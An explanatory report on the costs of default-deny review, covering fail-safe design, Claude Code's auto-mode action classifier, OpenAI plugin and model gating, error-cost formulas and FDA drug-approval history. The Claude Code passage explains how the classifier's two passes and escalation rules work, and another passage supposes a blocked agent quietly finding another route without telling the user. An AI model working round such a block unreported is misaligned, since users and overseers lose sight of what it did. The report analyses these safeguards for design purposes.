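# What default-deny review of AI capabilities costs, and who pays

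## What is default-deny review, and what can it be applied to?

Under a default-deny rule, nothing may go ahead until a gatekeeper approves it, as when a club admits only the people on its guest list. The gatekeeper can be a person, a company, a government agency or a computer program. Under a default-allow rule, anything may go ahead unless someone has forbidden it, as when a club admits everyone except known troublemakers.

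Default-deny review of AI applies the first rule to AI capabilities. A capability, in this sense, is anything an AI system is able or permitted to do, from a single action such as deleting a file up to everything a released model can do. (Computer security has an older and much narrower meaning for the word: an unforgeable digital ticket that lets its holder use something.)

A definition in the glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, pairs a "default deny all or allow by exception" policy with "a clear, concise, timely process for adding exceptions". An exception is a recorded permission to depart from the rule, usually with conditions and an end date. The process matters because, without a quick route to exceptions, default-deny is close to a ban for anyone with an unusual need. A guide by CodePath explains that NIST's security controls call default-deny "allow-by-exception" and default-allow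 "deny-by-exception". These names can mislead, because the one that starts with "allow" refers to the stricter rule.

### Fail-safe defaults

The classic statement of the idea is in Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which lists eight design principles for computers that many people share. The second, "fail-safe defaults", is to base access decisions "on permission rather than exclusion". They credited it to E. Glaser, who had suggested it ten years earlier.

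They argue that designers of a large system will never think properly about every object in it, and that the objects they neglect are safer closed than open. They also argue that mistakes are easier to notice when access is denied by default. Suppose an engineer writes the access rules for a payroll file and forgets a name. If the rules list the people who may open the file, a clerk who needs it is locked out and complains, and the engineer soon adds the name. If the rules list the people who may not open it, the forgotten person can read everyone's salary. Nobody complains about having too much access, and normal use of the system doesn't reveal the mistake, so it can go unnoticed for years.

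Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* gives an emergency exit as an everyday example of default deny. Outsiders cannot come in through it, and insiders may use it only in an emergency.

A neighbouring principle on the 1975 list, least privilege, holds that every program and user should have only the permissions the job requires. Organisations never fully followed it because, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026), they could not issue a human employee new permissions for every task and settled for broader permissions by job role. An AI agent, meaning a program in which a language model carries out tasks by running commands and using tools, receives its task as text, which software can read to work out the permissions for each task. This would make strict default-deny far less work to run than it was in 1975, though *Authorization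 Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that the boundaries of a task can be ambiguous and that a manipulated prompt may call for more permissions than the user intended. The default-deny principle has carried over to agents almost unchanged, and *Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) states it as "No grant, no effect."

The argument about mistakes holds only if somebody notices the refusal. The clerk knows that the payroll file exists, that she needs it and whom to call. People outside a company are unlikely to notice the refusal of a product they never saw.

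Critics of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a new drug before a company may sell it, have made this point for decades. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* compares two sick children. If an approved drug harms the first child, television crews come to the hospital. If the second child dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, the parents probably never learn that the drug existed. The paper concludes that approving a bad drug is a "self-correcting" error and that refusing a good one is not. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2014) likewise find that the FDA gives too much weight to errors of commission relative to errors of omission, and that its wish to avoid blame makes this worse.

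That is the opposite of Saltzer and Schroeder's argument, but both can be right, because a mistaken refusal is easy to notice when it locks someone out of a file and hard to notice when it blocks an unknown drug.

A bad approval can do serious harm before it is corrected, however. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of advanced AI models, describes the case of Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid medicine that an American company began selling in 1937. The company's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and the liquid was poisonous. Doctors' reports exposed the error about a month after the shipments went out, but more than 100 people still died.

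### An action, a tool, a model

The smallest thing a reviewer can refuse is a single action by an agent. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, originally ran a command or changed a file only after its user approved. In August 2026, Anthropic replaced this default on several of its paid plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026), where a classifier, a model that sorts actions into safe and dangerous, now decides in the user's place.

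Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how auto mode reviews an agent's actions. Reading and searching files need no review, because they are on a fixed list of safe operations. Edits inside the project folder also pass, since the user can inspect them later. Everything else, including most shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier. A fast first pass answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The classifier treats anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. Three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, bring the human back in. This is still default-deny, because the fixed list works as a standing approval and anything outside the standing approvals must be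 approved before it can run.

A platform can apply default-deny review to the tools it admits. OpenAI keeps a directory of plugins, which add outside services or instructions to ChatGPT and to its programming agent Codex. According to OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin*, a developer first verifies an identity, uploads the package and fixes any errors found by automated checks. If the plugin connects to an outside server, the developer also supplies five test cases in which the plugin should act, three in which it should not, and a video walkthrough, plus a working test account if the service requires a login. Reviewers then decide whether to approve the plugin. The developer can still change the tools on an outside server after approval, so OpenAI scans the server daily. New tools "remain unavailable until approved", and if OpenAI holds back an update to an existing tool, that tool keeps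 its old approved description. Developers can appeal, but automatic updates stop during an appeal.

The largest unit that default-deny review can be applied to is a whole model. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its own safety framework. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's rules therefore required extra safeguards before launch, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026) also reported.

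In that case, the same company applied for approval and decided whether to grant it. Review can also start before release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal use and public release, and OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. *Certified Safe* proposes that a government regulator make the decision, starting before training. The US government did hold models back in 2026, in a process that the libertarian Cato Institute thinks may amount to an "FDA for AI" in practice.

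The larger the unit under review, the harder it is to say exactly what the reviewer has approved. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, point out that a drug regulator approves a molecule that stays the same. Companies that build on an AI model can retrain it or wrap it in new software, which changes its risks. Nobody has settled when a modified model becomes a new product that needs a new approval.

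Refusals also get harder to see. When Claude Code asked about every command, users knew about every refusal because they made it themselves. If a blocked agent finds another route without telling the user, the block causes less disruption, but the user may never learn that it was a mistake. When a plugin is rejected, its developer knows, but the people who would have used it don't. The public may know that a model like Astra exists, but no one can list what they would have done with it.

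### Bans, monitoring and liability

A ban differs from default-deny review because no evidence can overturn it. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* contain both. A developer can earn approval for a note-taking plugin with good test cases, but not for one that sells firearms or malware, whatever evidence the developer submits. Claude Code's classifier has a similar category of "hard denies", which includes sending secrets outside the organisation. A user who wants to do that has to leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

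Monitoring starts after release. OpenAI's guidelines also allow for this, letting the company remove an approved plugin that it later finds in violation. Monitoring lets useful things out sooner, but it protects people only if someone does the follow-up work. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008, which found that five years later, companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to do follow-up studies.

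Liability comes later still, when someone has been harmed and a court makes someone else pay for it. Its great attraction is that it leaves harmless products alone, but a rich enough firm can treat the payments as a running expense. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) similarly complains that large technology firms build regulatory fines into their annual budgets. A firm that cannot sell without approval has a stronger reason to comply. Carpenter and Ezell note that many industries are subject to several of these systems at once.

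Whether a review system is default-deny sometimes depends on what happens when the reviewer does nothing. Under the US drug law of 1938, a drug could go on sale if the FDA had not rejected it within sixty days, which was closer to default-allow with a waiting period.

### Four outcomes and a muddle of names

A reviewer can be right in two ways and wrong in two ways.

| | The request would do more good than harm | The request would do more harm than good |
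|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer approves** | Correct approval | Wrongful approval |
| **Reviewer refuses** | Wrongful denial | Correct denial |

The table's entries depend on three rates. The base rate (*p*) is the share of all requests that are harmful. The wrongful-denial rate (*f*) is the share of harmless requests that the reviewer refuses, and the miss rate (*m*) is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer lets through. Out of *N* requests, the reviewer makes *f*(1 − *p*)*N* wrongful denials and *mpN* wrongful approvals.

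Suppose a reviewer handles 10,000 requests, of which 1% are harmful, and wrongly refuses 5% of the harmless requests and misses 10% of the harmful ones. The reviewer stops 90 of the 100 harmful requests and refuses 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. About 85% of all refusals are therefore mistakes, even though the reviewer judges 95% of harmless requests correctly. The review could still be worthwhile if the 90 harmful requests would have done enough damage, and a break-even formula can be used to calculate how much is enough.

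The literature has no common vocabulary for the two errors, and some of the words swap places from one field to the next.

| Where the words appear | Wrongful approval | Wrongful denial |
|---|---|---|
| Drug trials and most writing on drug approval | Type I error, false positive | Type II error, false negative |
| Some writing on drug approval | Type II error | Type I error |
| Programs that block dangerous actions | False negative | False positive |

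The meanings swap because drug trials and blocking programs test for different things. A drug trial tests whether a drug works, so a false positive puts a useless or harmful drug on the market. A blocking program tests for danger, so a false positive stops something harmless. Anthropic uses the words in this second way for Claude Code. *The Australian experiment*, an article on public funding for new medical procedures, follows the usual drug convention. Usage varies even within the drug debate. *FDA Policies Kill*, a Creators Syndicate column, makes the same complaint as other FDA critics but reverses the two types of error.

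### What a refusal can cost

The most familiar drawback of default-deny review is delay, when people go without a product that is eventually approved. This can happen even when no one doubts the product. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* quotes Henry Miller, who led the FDA team reviewing genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, while the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign, because such a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

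If approval is never given, the whole benefit of what was refused is lost. For an agent's command, that loss may be the minute it takes to do the task another way, but for a medicine or an AI model it can be very large and is inherently hard to measure.

Some projects never reach the reviewer because the developer reads the requirements, estimates the expense and builds something else. Refusal statistics, including the wrongful-denial rate, miss these projects because they count only requests that somebody made. Even a reviewer who never refuses a harmless request can therefore deter projects. The effect is probably greatest for small organisations, which Carpenter and Ezell expect to have fewer resources for rigorous compliance and reporting.

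Review also takes labour, most of it by the applicant. Carpenter and Ezell observe that the main expense of drug regulation is the experiments that come before the agency's decision. Some of that expense is useful, because companies test more than they otherwise would and some of the tests find real dangers. With AI agents, the labour is mostly attention. Anthropic says that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day through permission prompts. It also reports that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests (proposed code changes), though the people who chose to switch may have been more productive to begin with. *Access Control for Agentic AI* recommends that designers measure the burden of interruptions directly, and *Authorization Architectures* recommends that they count false denials, user burden and delay alongside prevented attacks.

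People who find a gatekeeper too slow or too strict also look for a way around it. On a large scale this becomes displacement, where work, users or investment move somewhere the gatekeeper does not cover. OpenAI officially allows a small workaround of this kind. Its directory does not accept plugins that rely on a feature called lifecycle hooks, but the company tells their developers to let users install them by hand. Other workarounds remove the protection altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips the permission prompts, which leaves no reviewer to stop a harmful command.

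## How should wrongful denials be weighed against wrongful approvals?

To compare wrongful denials with wrongful approvals, a gatekeeper has to measure both in the same unit, such as dollars, hours or years of healthy life. Let *H* be the loss when the gatekeeper approves a harmful request, and *B* the benefit lost when it refuses a harmless one.

### The break-even formulas

Suppose that nobody can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, so the only options are to allow everything or deny everything. If a share *p* of requests is harmful, allowing everything costs *pH* per request on average, and denying everything costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Denial is cheaper when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*. Collecting the terms with *p* on one side gives *p*(*B* + *H*) > *B*, so the rule is to deny when

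*p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

Suppose a harmful request does $50,000 of damage and a harmless one is worth $100. Denying every request is then better than approving every request if more than 100/50,100 of them, or about 0.2%, are harmful. At that threshold, denying everything turns away 500 useful requests for each harmful one. If the damage were only $100, more than half of all requests would have to be harmful for denial to be better.

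Now add a reviewer with wrongful-denial rate *f* and miss rate *m*, who costs *c* per request in wages, computing or waiting time. Some harm still gets past the reviewer (*pmH*), some harmless requests are still lost ((1 − *p*)*fB*), and somebody has to pay *c*. Comparing that total with the two blanket rules gives two conditions:

- Review beats allowing everything when *p*(1 − *m*)*H* > (1 − *p*)*fB* + *c*. The left side is the harm that the reviewer stops.
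- Review beats denying everything when (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)*B* > *pmH* + *c*. The left side is the benefit that the reviewer lets through.

In this example, a harmful request still causes $50,000 of harm if approved (*H*), and a harmless one still brings $100 in benefits (*B*). Harmful requests make up 0.5% of the total (*p*). The reviewer refuses 5% of harmless requests (*f*), approves 10% of harmful ones (*m*) and costs $5 per request (*c*). Allowing everything costs an average of $250 per request, and denying everything costs $99.50. Review costs about $35, made up of $25 in missed harm, $4.98 in lost benefits and $5 for the reviewer. That is far less than either alternative, even though about 92% of the requests this reviewer refuses are harmless.

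The same arithmetic applies to the reviewer who, out of 10,000 requests, stopped 90 harmful ones and wrongly refused 495 harmless ones. If review is free, it is better than allowing everything when a harmful request does more than 5.5 times as much damage as a harmless one does good. If each review costs $5 and a harmless request is worth $100, a harmful request has to do more than about $1,100 in damage for review to be better.

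*H* is usually the hardest number to estimate, but the best choice often doesn't depend on its exact value. With the other figures of the $35 example unchanged, review is the cheapest option for any *H* between about $2,200 and $179,000. Below that range it is cheaper to allow everything, and above it the harm that the reviewer misses outweighs all the good that review makes possible. Reducing the share of harmful requests the reviewer misses from 10% to 5% would double the upper limit. A rough guess at *H* may therefore be enough for a file deletion, but it won't be enough for a whole model if estimates of the worst case differ by a factor of a thousand, or if the harm is irreversible and nobody agrees on a price for it.

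### What the default decides

Reviewers sometimes can't reach a verdict because they lack information, run out of time or find the evidence evenly balanced. If they decide every other case on its merits, the default only affects these unresolved cases. *B*/(*B* + *H*) should therefore be compared with the base rate among the unresolved cases, which can be very different from the base rate among all requests.

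Suppose the reviewer in the example runs out of time and leaves a random selection of requests unresolved. Then 0.5% of those requests are harmful, which is above the 0.2% threshold, so the default should be to deny them. If attackers disguise their requests, so that 20% of harmful requests but only 2% of harmless ones remain unresolved, the harmful share of unresolved requests rises to 4.8% and the case for denial is much stronger.

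But the unresolved requests can also be safer than average. A reviewer might recognise nearly all the harmful requests and be unsure mainly about unusual harmless ones. If 1% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones remain unresolved, only 0.05% of the unresolved requests are harmful. The gatekeeper should then allow them by default, even though denying everything would be right if there were no reviewer. With the weights assumed here for the two kinds of error, default-allow becomes the better policy once harmless requests are about 2.5 times as likely as harmful ones to remain unresolved.

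A gatekeeper can find out why its reviewers got stuck by fully investigating a random sample of unresolved cases. Without that sample, its choice of default rests largely on a guess.

### Several approvals in a row

Large organisations often require more than one approval. *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, by the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz (1985; published in the *American Economic Review* in 1986), compares two ways of using two fallible reviewers. In a "hierarchy", both must approve a project. In a "polyarchy", a project that one reviewer rejects can go to the other, and one approval is enough. If the reviewers are equally accurate in both systems, the hierarchy accepts fewer bad projects but also fewer good ones.

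The arrangement matters only for projects that one reviewer approves and the other rejects, so Sah and Stiglitz conclude that the right choice depends on whether these "mixed" projects are profitable on average. The same question arose for the unresolved cases. In the running example, if the reviewers make mistakes independently, 9.5% of harmless requests and 18% of harmful ones would get a mixed review. About 0.94% of the mixed requests would be harmful, well above the 0.2% threshold, so the gatekeeper should require both approvals.

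But each additional required approval also increases wrongful denials. If three reviewers must all agree and each refuses 5% of harmless requests, all three approve about 86% of harmless requests (0.95³). The system refuses the other 14%, nearly three times as many as one reviewer would, while the miss rate falls from 10% to 0.1%. The table gives the cost per request when each reviewer charges $5 and sees a request only if earlier decisions haven't settled it.

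| Arrangement | Harm let through | Benefit lost | Cost of reviewing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | $25.00 | $4.98 | $5.00 | $34.98 |
| Two reviewers, both must approve | $2.50 | $9.70 | $9.73 | $21.93 |
| Three reviewers, all must approve | $0.25 | $14.19 | $14.22 | $28.66 |
| Two reviewers, one approval is enough | $47.50 | $0.25 | $5.27 | $53.02 |

A second reviewer is worth adding, but not a third, who prevents another $2.25 of harm but costs $4.49 in lost benefits and as much again in reviewing. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) works out the best number of levels in general, which rises as the mix of projects gets worse and falls as each evaluation gets more expensive. If only 0.05% of requests in the example were harmful, a second reviewer would raise the total from $12.50 to $19.74.

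The last row of the table describes an appeal, in which a second reviewer can overturn the first one's refusal. Appeals almost eliminate wrongful denials, but they also give harmful requests a second chance at approval, which here makes them worse than a single review. They would be better only if the second reviewer missed fewer than 2% of harmful requests instead of 10%. That may be realistic if appeals get more time and better evidence than first reviews.

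All these figures rest on the optimistic assumption that the reviewers' errors are independent. Three people who read the same misleading description will tend to make the same mistake. If they always made the same mistakes, the second and third reviewers would stop nothing the first had missed, and the total would be about $44.

Reviewers may also set a lower bar when they know somebody else will check. Sah and Stiglitz find this for hierarchies in the 1985 model, where reviewers choose their own standards. Requiring three approvals might then block fewer than 14% of harmless requests, but it would also stop fewer harmful ones than the table shows.

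Sah and Stiglitz point out that a sequence of approvals also takes longer than asking everyone at once, and that a project may lose value in the meantime, for example in a race for a patent. A sequence saves very little money when most requests are harmless, even though the usual argument for it is that later reviewers needn't look at what earlier ones rejected. Asking all three reviewers at once would cost $15 per request instead of $14.22.

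In a close parallel from drug regulation, the FDA for decades generally expected two successful clinical trials before it approved a drug. According to ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Announces a Single Pivotal Trial as the New Default Standard*, a second trial cuts an inert substance's chance of passing from 250 in 10,000 to six in 10,000. But it also raises the chance of rejecting an effective drug, from 10% to 19% if each trial has a 90% chance of showing that the drug works.

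In February 2026 the FDA made one pivotal trial the default for drug approval. In *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, Prasad and Makary (2026) note that the law has allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and that this evidence can come from animal models or from other drugs of the same class. The new standard is therefore stricter than one trial alone, but how much stricter depends on the confirmatory evidence. Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* that former senior FDA officials criticised how the agency developed and announced the policy.

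### Pricing the errors in drug trials

The running example uses invented figures for the harm done by a wrongful denial and a wrongful approval. Montazerhodjat and Lo estimated the equivalent figures for drug trials from public health data in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (2015).

Designers of conventional drug trials allow a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass, then recruit enough patients to give an effective drug about an 80% or 90% chance of passing. In this report's terms, *m* is 2.5% and *f* is 10–20%. Montazerhodjat and Lo object that these conventions came from other industries, particularly manufacturing, and don't depend on how serious the disease is.

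In their model, a drug either works or has no benefit and harmful side effects. A drug that works improves the outcome by one-eighth of a standard deviation, a measure of how much patients differ from one another. Half of the patients in the trial get the drug, and the other half get a placebo or the existing treatment. The regulator chooses how many patients to enrol and how good the result must be for approval, so as to minimise the expected total of four losses:

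- If the regulator approves an ineffective drug, every patient with the disease suffers a loss *c*₁ from side effects.
- If it rejects an effective drug, every patient suffers a loss *c*₂ from the untreated disease.
- If the drug is ineffective, the trial patients who take it each suffer *c*₁ as well.
- If the drug is effective, a larger trial delays it for everyone. Each extra patient per arm costs 0.004% of the loss from rejecting the drug altogether, so a trial with 1,000 patients in each arm costs 4% of that loss. This figure is an assumption, not a measurement of what slow approvals have cost.

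The data come from the US Burden of Disease Study 2010. The severity of a disease is the number of deaths it causes plus the years people live with disability because of it, divided by the number of people who have the disease or died from it. On this scale, which runs from 0 to 1, pancreatic cancer scores 0.71 and prostate cancer 0.05. The same calculation for the adverse effects of medical treatment gives 0.07, which the model uses as *c*₁ for every drug. Rejecting a good drug for pancreatic cancer therefore does about ten times as much harm per patient as approving a useless one, while for prostate cancer approving a useless drug does more harm.

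Finally, the model assumes that half of the drugs entering such trials work. It then produces these optimal trials:

| Disease | Severity | Patients per arm | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 1,027 | 27.9% | 1.2% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 1,300 | 16.6% | 1.3% |
| Leukemia | 0.21 | 1,724 | 6.4% | 1.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 2,387 | 1.3% | 1.8% |
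| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 2,414 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| *Conventional trial with 90% power* | | 1,345 | 2.5% | 10.0% |

The best rate of approving ineffective drugs is above 2.5% for 20 of the 25 diseases in the study and below 2.5% for the other five: prostate cancer, breast cancer, diabetes, chronic kidney disease and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The conventional trial in the last row would be optimal only for a disease that affects about 17,500 Americans and has a severity of 0.02. Such a disease would be milder than any of the 25 and rarer than all but one of them, a form of viral pneumonia.

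The break-even formula leads to a trial that lets through more than a quarter of useless drugs. With *B* = 0.71 and *H* = 0.07, the regulator should refuse a pancreatic cancer drug only if, after the trial, the probability that it doesn't work is more than about 91%. For prostate cancer the threshold is roughly 40%. Under the pancreatic cancer rule, about 22% of approved drugs would be useless, which may be acceptable to patients who have no other treatment.

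The journal version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), reaches the same conclusion but gives ranges instead of single figures: 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

### How much depends on the assumptions

FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) cited the analysis as evidence that the FDA is "far too conservative". The pancreatic cancer figure is much too uncertain to support that conclusion, because it depends heavily on the assumption that half of the drugs work.

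Montazerhodjat and Lo show that if 60% of drugs work rather than 50%, the best rate of approving ineffective drugs for pancreatic cancer rises from 27.9% to 51.2%. But the share that work could also be lower. Putting 20% into the formulas in the paper's appendix gives a best rate of about 7%, and 10% gives 3.9%, not far from the conventional 2.5%. If a regulator used the 27.9% rule when only one drug in ten worked, about 72% of the drugs it approved would be ineffective. The best rate also depends on *c*₁. If side effects were twice as bad as the average for medical treatment, the best rate at a 50% share would be about 13%.

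The model also assumes a fixed supply of drugs. Strict standards require larger, more expensive trials, which discourage companies from developing drugs, and this is a reason to be more lenient than the model implies. But leniency also gives a company with a weak drug more reason to pay for a trial, because an ineffective drug has a 28% chance of passing instead of 2.5%. The share of effective drugs among those tested would then fall. Sah and Stiglitz make the general point that a system's acceptance rates change the incentives of the people who come up with projects. Any gatekeeper that loosens its standard should therefore expect *p* to change and measure it again.

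Another difficulty is whose losses to count. Burden-of-disease data give an outcome the same weight whatever the patient thinks of it. *Patient-Centered Clinical Trial Design for Heart Failure Devices via Bayesian Decision Analysis* (Chaudhuri, Adamson and colleagues, 2023) used patients' own preferences instead. Heart failure patients chose between imaginary devices that differed in the risk of death or complications and in the extra years of life they offered. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much patients would lose from each kind of error.

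For a trial with 600 patients per arm, the optimal rate of approving ineffective devices was 3.2%. It could be below 2.5% for riskier devices and for patients who particularly disliked risk. Device manufacturers helped pay for the work and employed several of its authors, so one might have expected a more permissive answer, though the FDA also contributed money and staff. Heart failure is a serious disease, so this result is some evidence that the conventional standard isn't always far too strict, at least for medical devices.

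### The FDA's 2026 draft guidance

In January 2026 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products*, that could allow calculations of this kind. The draft isn't binding. It covers Bayesian trials, which combine new data with a "prior", a statement of what people knew about the drug before the trial.

The draft describes three ways to decide whether such a trial has succeeded. The company can keep the usual limit, so that an ineffective drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. It can instead require a high probability, given the prior and the data, that the drug works, which limits the chance that a drug that passes is ineffective. Or it can follow Montazerhodjat and Lo and choose the standard that minimises expected loss, counting both the harm from approving an ineffective drug and the harm from not approving an effective one.

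The FDA no longer insists on the usual limit when a trial uses an informative prior, one that brings in outside evidence. In *FDA Draft Guidance for the Use of Bayesian Methods in Clinical Trials*, Gelman, van Zwet and Więcek call this a major break with the past. It is less clear how far the third option will change decisions. Witold Więcek welcomed it on Gelman's blog, but he noted that the relevant passage is a single, very general paragraph and found it hard to imagine a company confidently building a trial around it. The draft also gives no values for the two losses.

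The company that wants approval also proposes the prior, and Gelman and colleagues warn that it could use a favourable one to hide optimistic assumptions. They recommend that companies state the prior clearly and show reviewers how much it affects the result. In its draft, the FDA asks companies to fix and justify the prior in advance, and suggests a sceptical one when closely related drugs have repeatedly failed. For a disease like pancreatic cancer, the choice of prior could matter more than the choice of formula, because raising the assumed share of effective drugs from 10% to 60% changes the best standard from 3.9% to 51.2%.

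An AI company that reviews its own model has even more room to choose convenient numbers, because it can supply the base rate, the weights for wrongful denials and wrongful approvals, and the reviewer. If it published its numbers before the review, outsiders could at least redo the calculation with their own.

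## What did slow drug approval cost, and what did faster approval cost?

Since 1938, the United States has required companies to apply to the FDA before selling a new drug. Congress made the process much stricter in 1962 and much faster in 1992, and researchers have used both changes to estimate the harm caused by slow and fast approval.

### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The 1938 law required proof only of safety, and it let a drug go on sale after sixty days unless the FDA objected. The FDA could extend that period to 180 days.

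In 1959, Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the drug industry. According to Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), a major complaint at the hearings was that companies made minor changes to existing drugs, patented the results and sold them at high prices with exaggerated claims. Kefauver wanted the government to check such claims before a drug went on sale.

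Congress might never have agreed without thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 babies worldwide whose mothers took it during pregnancy. The FDA had put off approving it, so it never went on general sale in the US, but some American doctors had received it for loosely regulated experiments.

The law that followed required proof that a drug was effective as well as safe, and gave the FDA control over clinical trials. It also abolished the time limit. From then on, no drug could enter the market without the agency's explicit approval, so a drug stayed off the market if the FDA did nothing (Philipson and Sun 2007, *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*).

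The FDA kept thalidomide out under the old rules, so the case is weaker evidence for the new ones than it may seem. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, estimates that approval would have caused 10,000 to 19,000 casualties in the US, but doubts that more laboratory testing would have exposed the danger, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments did not detect it. The FDA avoided the disaster because it waited while people in other countries took the drug. If every country had waited, the birth defects might have appeared only after approval.

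### The fall in new drugs

From 1951 to 1962, American companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients each year. From 1963 to 1970, the average was 16.1. To estimate how much of this fall the law caused, Peltzman built a model that predicted the number of new drugs from the size of the prescription market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already developed. He fitted it to data from 1948–62. For the following years, it predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so he attributed the whole fall to the law.

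The harm from losing 25 drugs a year depends on whether those drugs worked. Peltzman found that sales of ineffective drugs had already been falling quickly before 1962, as doctors learned from experience. Mulligan (2021) adds in *Peltzman Revisited* that drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective made up a slightly larger share of sales after the law than before it. Peltzman concluded that the law harmed consumers about as much as a 5–10% tax on drugs would have.

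However, the forecast rests on only 15 years of data. Gieringer, who also thinks the law did more harm than good, notes that the decline began some months before the law took effect and that other countries had a similar decline. Thalidomide had also made the public more anxious about drug safety, so companies might have become more careful without a new law. Peltzman also measured the value of drugs by their sales, but worthless medicines have often sold well. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) published a critique of Peltzman's paper in the same journal.

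Peltzman's comparison with Britain deals with some of these objections. The US introduced 1.13 times as many new drugs as Britain in 1960–61, but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a relative fall of 54%. His model implied a somewhat larger fall of 66% for the later period. The true effect could be larger than this comparison suggests, because British companies that hoped to sell in America also had to consider American rules.

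In 1974, the pharmacologists William Wardell and Louis Lasagna compared in more detail which drugs doctors in each country could prescribe, and found that American doctors had fewer potentially valuable ones. Congress's General Accounting Office later found that four out of five foreign countries approved drugs 6 to 18 months faster than the US. Critics called the gap the "drug lag".

Getting a drug earlier doesn't always benefit patients. In the 1960s, British patients could buy an unusually concentrated asthma inhaler that companies never submitted for approval in the US. Gieringer estimates that it killed about 3,500 children in Britain and elsewhere. British doctors could also prescribe practolol, a heart drug that was never sold in the US. It led to about 1,000 injury claims, and doctors discovered its side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use. A list of drugs available only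 in Britain would have made both look like losses for American patients.

### Estimating deaths from delay

Gieringer made the best-known estimate of how many people the drug lag killed. He took diseases whose death rates had fallen between 1950 and 1977 and consulted medical experts to estimate how much of the fall was due to new drugs. He estimated that by the end of the period, new drugs were preventing between 43 and 102 deaths per 100,000 people each year, with the low end leaving out tuberculosis. Spread over 27 years, the death rate improved by about 1.6 to 3.8 per 100,000 each year because of new drugs. A country of 200 million people that is always one year behind in getting new drugs would suffer 3,200 to 7,600 extra deaths a year, or 32,000 to 76,000 per decade.

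Reports at the time put the average approval time for important drugs at between 8 and 19 months. Slow approval caused an estimated 21,000 to 51,000 deaths per decade if the average was 8 months, and 51,000 to 120,000 if it was 19, which is where the often-quoted range of 21,000 to 120,000 comes from. Gieringer compared American drug disasters with those in other developed countries and estimated that the FDA's greater strictness prevented 5,000 to 10,000 casualties per decade. That figure includes injuries, while the estimates for slow approval count only deaths.

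These numbers are very rough. Gieringer says that most of the improvement came from drugs approved before 1962, when delays were relatively short. The method also assumes that a drug approved a year earlier delivers all its benefits a year earlier. But blood-pressure drugs account for most of the lives saved, and doctors made little use of them until public campaigns promoted them more than a decade after the first approvals. The calculation also treats the entire review period as avoidable delay, though a regulator needs some of that time to catch bad drugs. It leaves out disability and any drugs that regulation prevented altogether, so the true harm could also be greater.

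The estimate of casualties avoided has a different weakness, which is that it covers only accidents with at least 100 known deaths or disabling injuries. Doctors noticed thalidomide's harm because the limb defects it caused are otherwise very rare. A drug that caused thousands of extra heart attacks might not have been counted, because heart attacks are so common.

In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol, one of the heart drugs called beta blockers, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that this use could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. The main study had appeared seven months earlier, so by that estimate, approving the drug then could have prevented about 4,000 to 5,800 deaths. Wardell argued that good evidence for beta blockers had existed since 1974, in which case the number would be 45,000 to 70,000.

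The larger figure relies on hindsight, because promising early evidence is often wrong and a regulator that always acted on it would also approve many failures. American doctors could already prescribe propranolol, an older beta blocker, though they were reluctant to use it for a purpose the FDA hadn't approved. Even the smaller figure is based on the assumption that everyone who could benefit would have started treatment at once. The smaller figure is still the most convincing number in this literature, because it concerns a known drug, a known benefit and a short delay after good evidence.

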